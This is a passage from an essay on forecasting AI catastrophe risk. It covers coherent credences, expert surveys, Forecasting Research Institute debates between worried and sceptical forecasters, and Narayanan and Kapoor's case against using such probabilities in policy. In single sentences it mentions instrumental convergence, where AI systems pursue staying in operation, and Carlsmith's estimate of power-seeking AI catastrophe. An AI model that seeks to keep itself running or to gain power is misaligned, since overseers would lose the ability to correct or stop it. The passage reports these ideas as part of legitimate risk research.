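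Coherence limits what a person can say about how future evidence would change her credences. Suppose a sceptic has a credence of one in a million in an AI catastrophe and one in 100 in an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. She says that such an attack would raise her credence in a catastrophe to one in a thousand. These credences are incoherent because her prior must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what she claims. She must think the attack is less likely than she says, or that it would raise her credence less, or that a catastrophe is already more likely than she says.

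### Experts who have talked it over

In a 2025 study, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on how familiar they were with AI safety ideas and how they reacted to the arguments. The experts fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from arguments that one side has never considered, rather than from different priors. Field's data cannot establish this, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

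Over several months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, try to persuade each other. Hardly anyone changed their mind, and at the end the median credence in human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

The institute then brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for eight weeks in 2023. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent among the worried and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer, but even the best of these would have closed only a small part of the gap. The theorems on merging do not guarantee more than this. The two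 sides disagreed more about how soon and in what way AI would go badly than about whether it would. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction, or to a collapse in population or well-being, within 1,000 years was 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the sceptics.

The institute later checked the forecasts from 2022 that had come due. The AI experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A system reached that standard in time, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The result is much weaker evidence about risk, because a person can expect rapid progress and still expect people to stay in control.

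### Should the numbers inform policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic of her estimate. She can extrapolate from similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. Or she can offer her own judgement, which they call a feeling dressed up as a number. They add that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

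They argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of a small risk, because it hardly shows whether she exaggerates such risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first has the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

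Those totals apply when the two forecasters predict different events, so that luck affects each score separately. If they predict the same events, roughly 100,000 are enough on either score. About 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1 percent. The better forecaster would expect five of those to happen and the other would expect ten, so in principle the outcomes would reveal the exaggeration. But nobody has 1,000 resolved forecasts about events of this kind, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, so their main worry still stands.

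Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to work on its risks, and the logarithmic score penalizes a credence of 0 without limit if the event happens, so they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best to report the high end. The selection argument is good, but the scoring argument is weaker because, as they concede in a note, a strictly proper score rewards reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2 percent or one in a million should report about 1 percent, which is her credence by the rule for averaging over unknown chances.

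Defenders of forecasting reply that nobody can avoid estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a judgement of probability without a number. Putting a number on it lets others check it against the speaker's other opinions, as with the sceptic and the power grid. Numbers can also show how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting unusual events only when they resolve within weeks and news about them keeps arriving.

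Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different uses of these estimates. A survey average is a bad basis for a law, because nobody can say what evidence it rests on. That objection is much weaker against an estimate that comes with its steps and reasons, because a minister can examine and reject them.

### What an estimator can report

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 2021 numbers can report a credence of 5 percent that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. She should list the six probabilities multiplied to get this figure, and say that shifting each by up to five percentage points gives results from 3 to 8 percent and that the figure excludes misuse and unknown causes. If she starts from a reference class, she should name it and show the result of another reasonable choice. She can report the Bayes factor she assigns to any new evidence separately,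 so that readers with other priors can apply it to their own. Reporting the credence to two decimal places would overstate the precision of her method.

Someone estimating the risk can also work out which decisions depend on the number. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a fifth, and society would accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe to avoid paying for it. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5 percent, so the two sides in the 2023 debate, at 20 and 0.12 percent, should disagree about it. If the cost is a tenth as large, the threshold is 0.05 percent, and both should accept the measure. This calculation assumes that the measure would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that restrictions on AI development would do so, and the published estimates of catastrophe don't help settle that question, because nearly all of them omit what governments and companies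 are assumed to do in the meantime.
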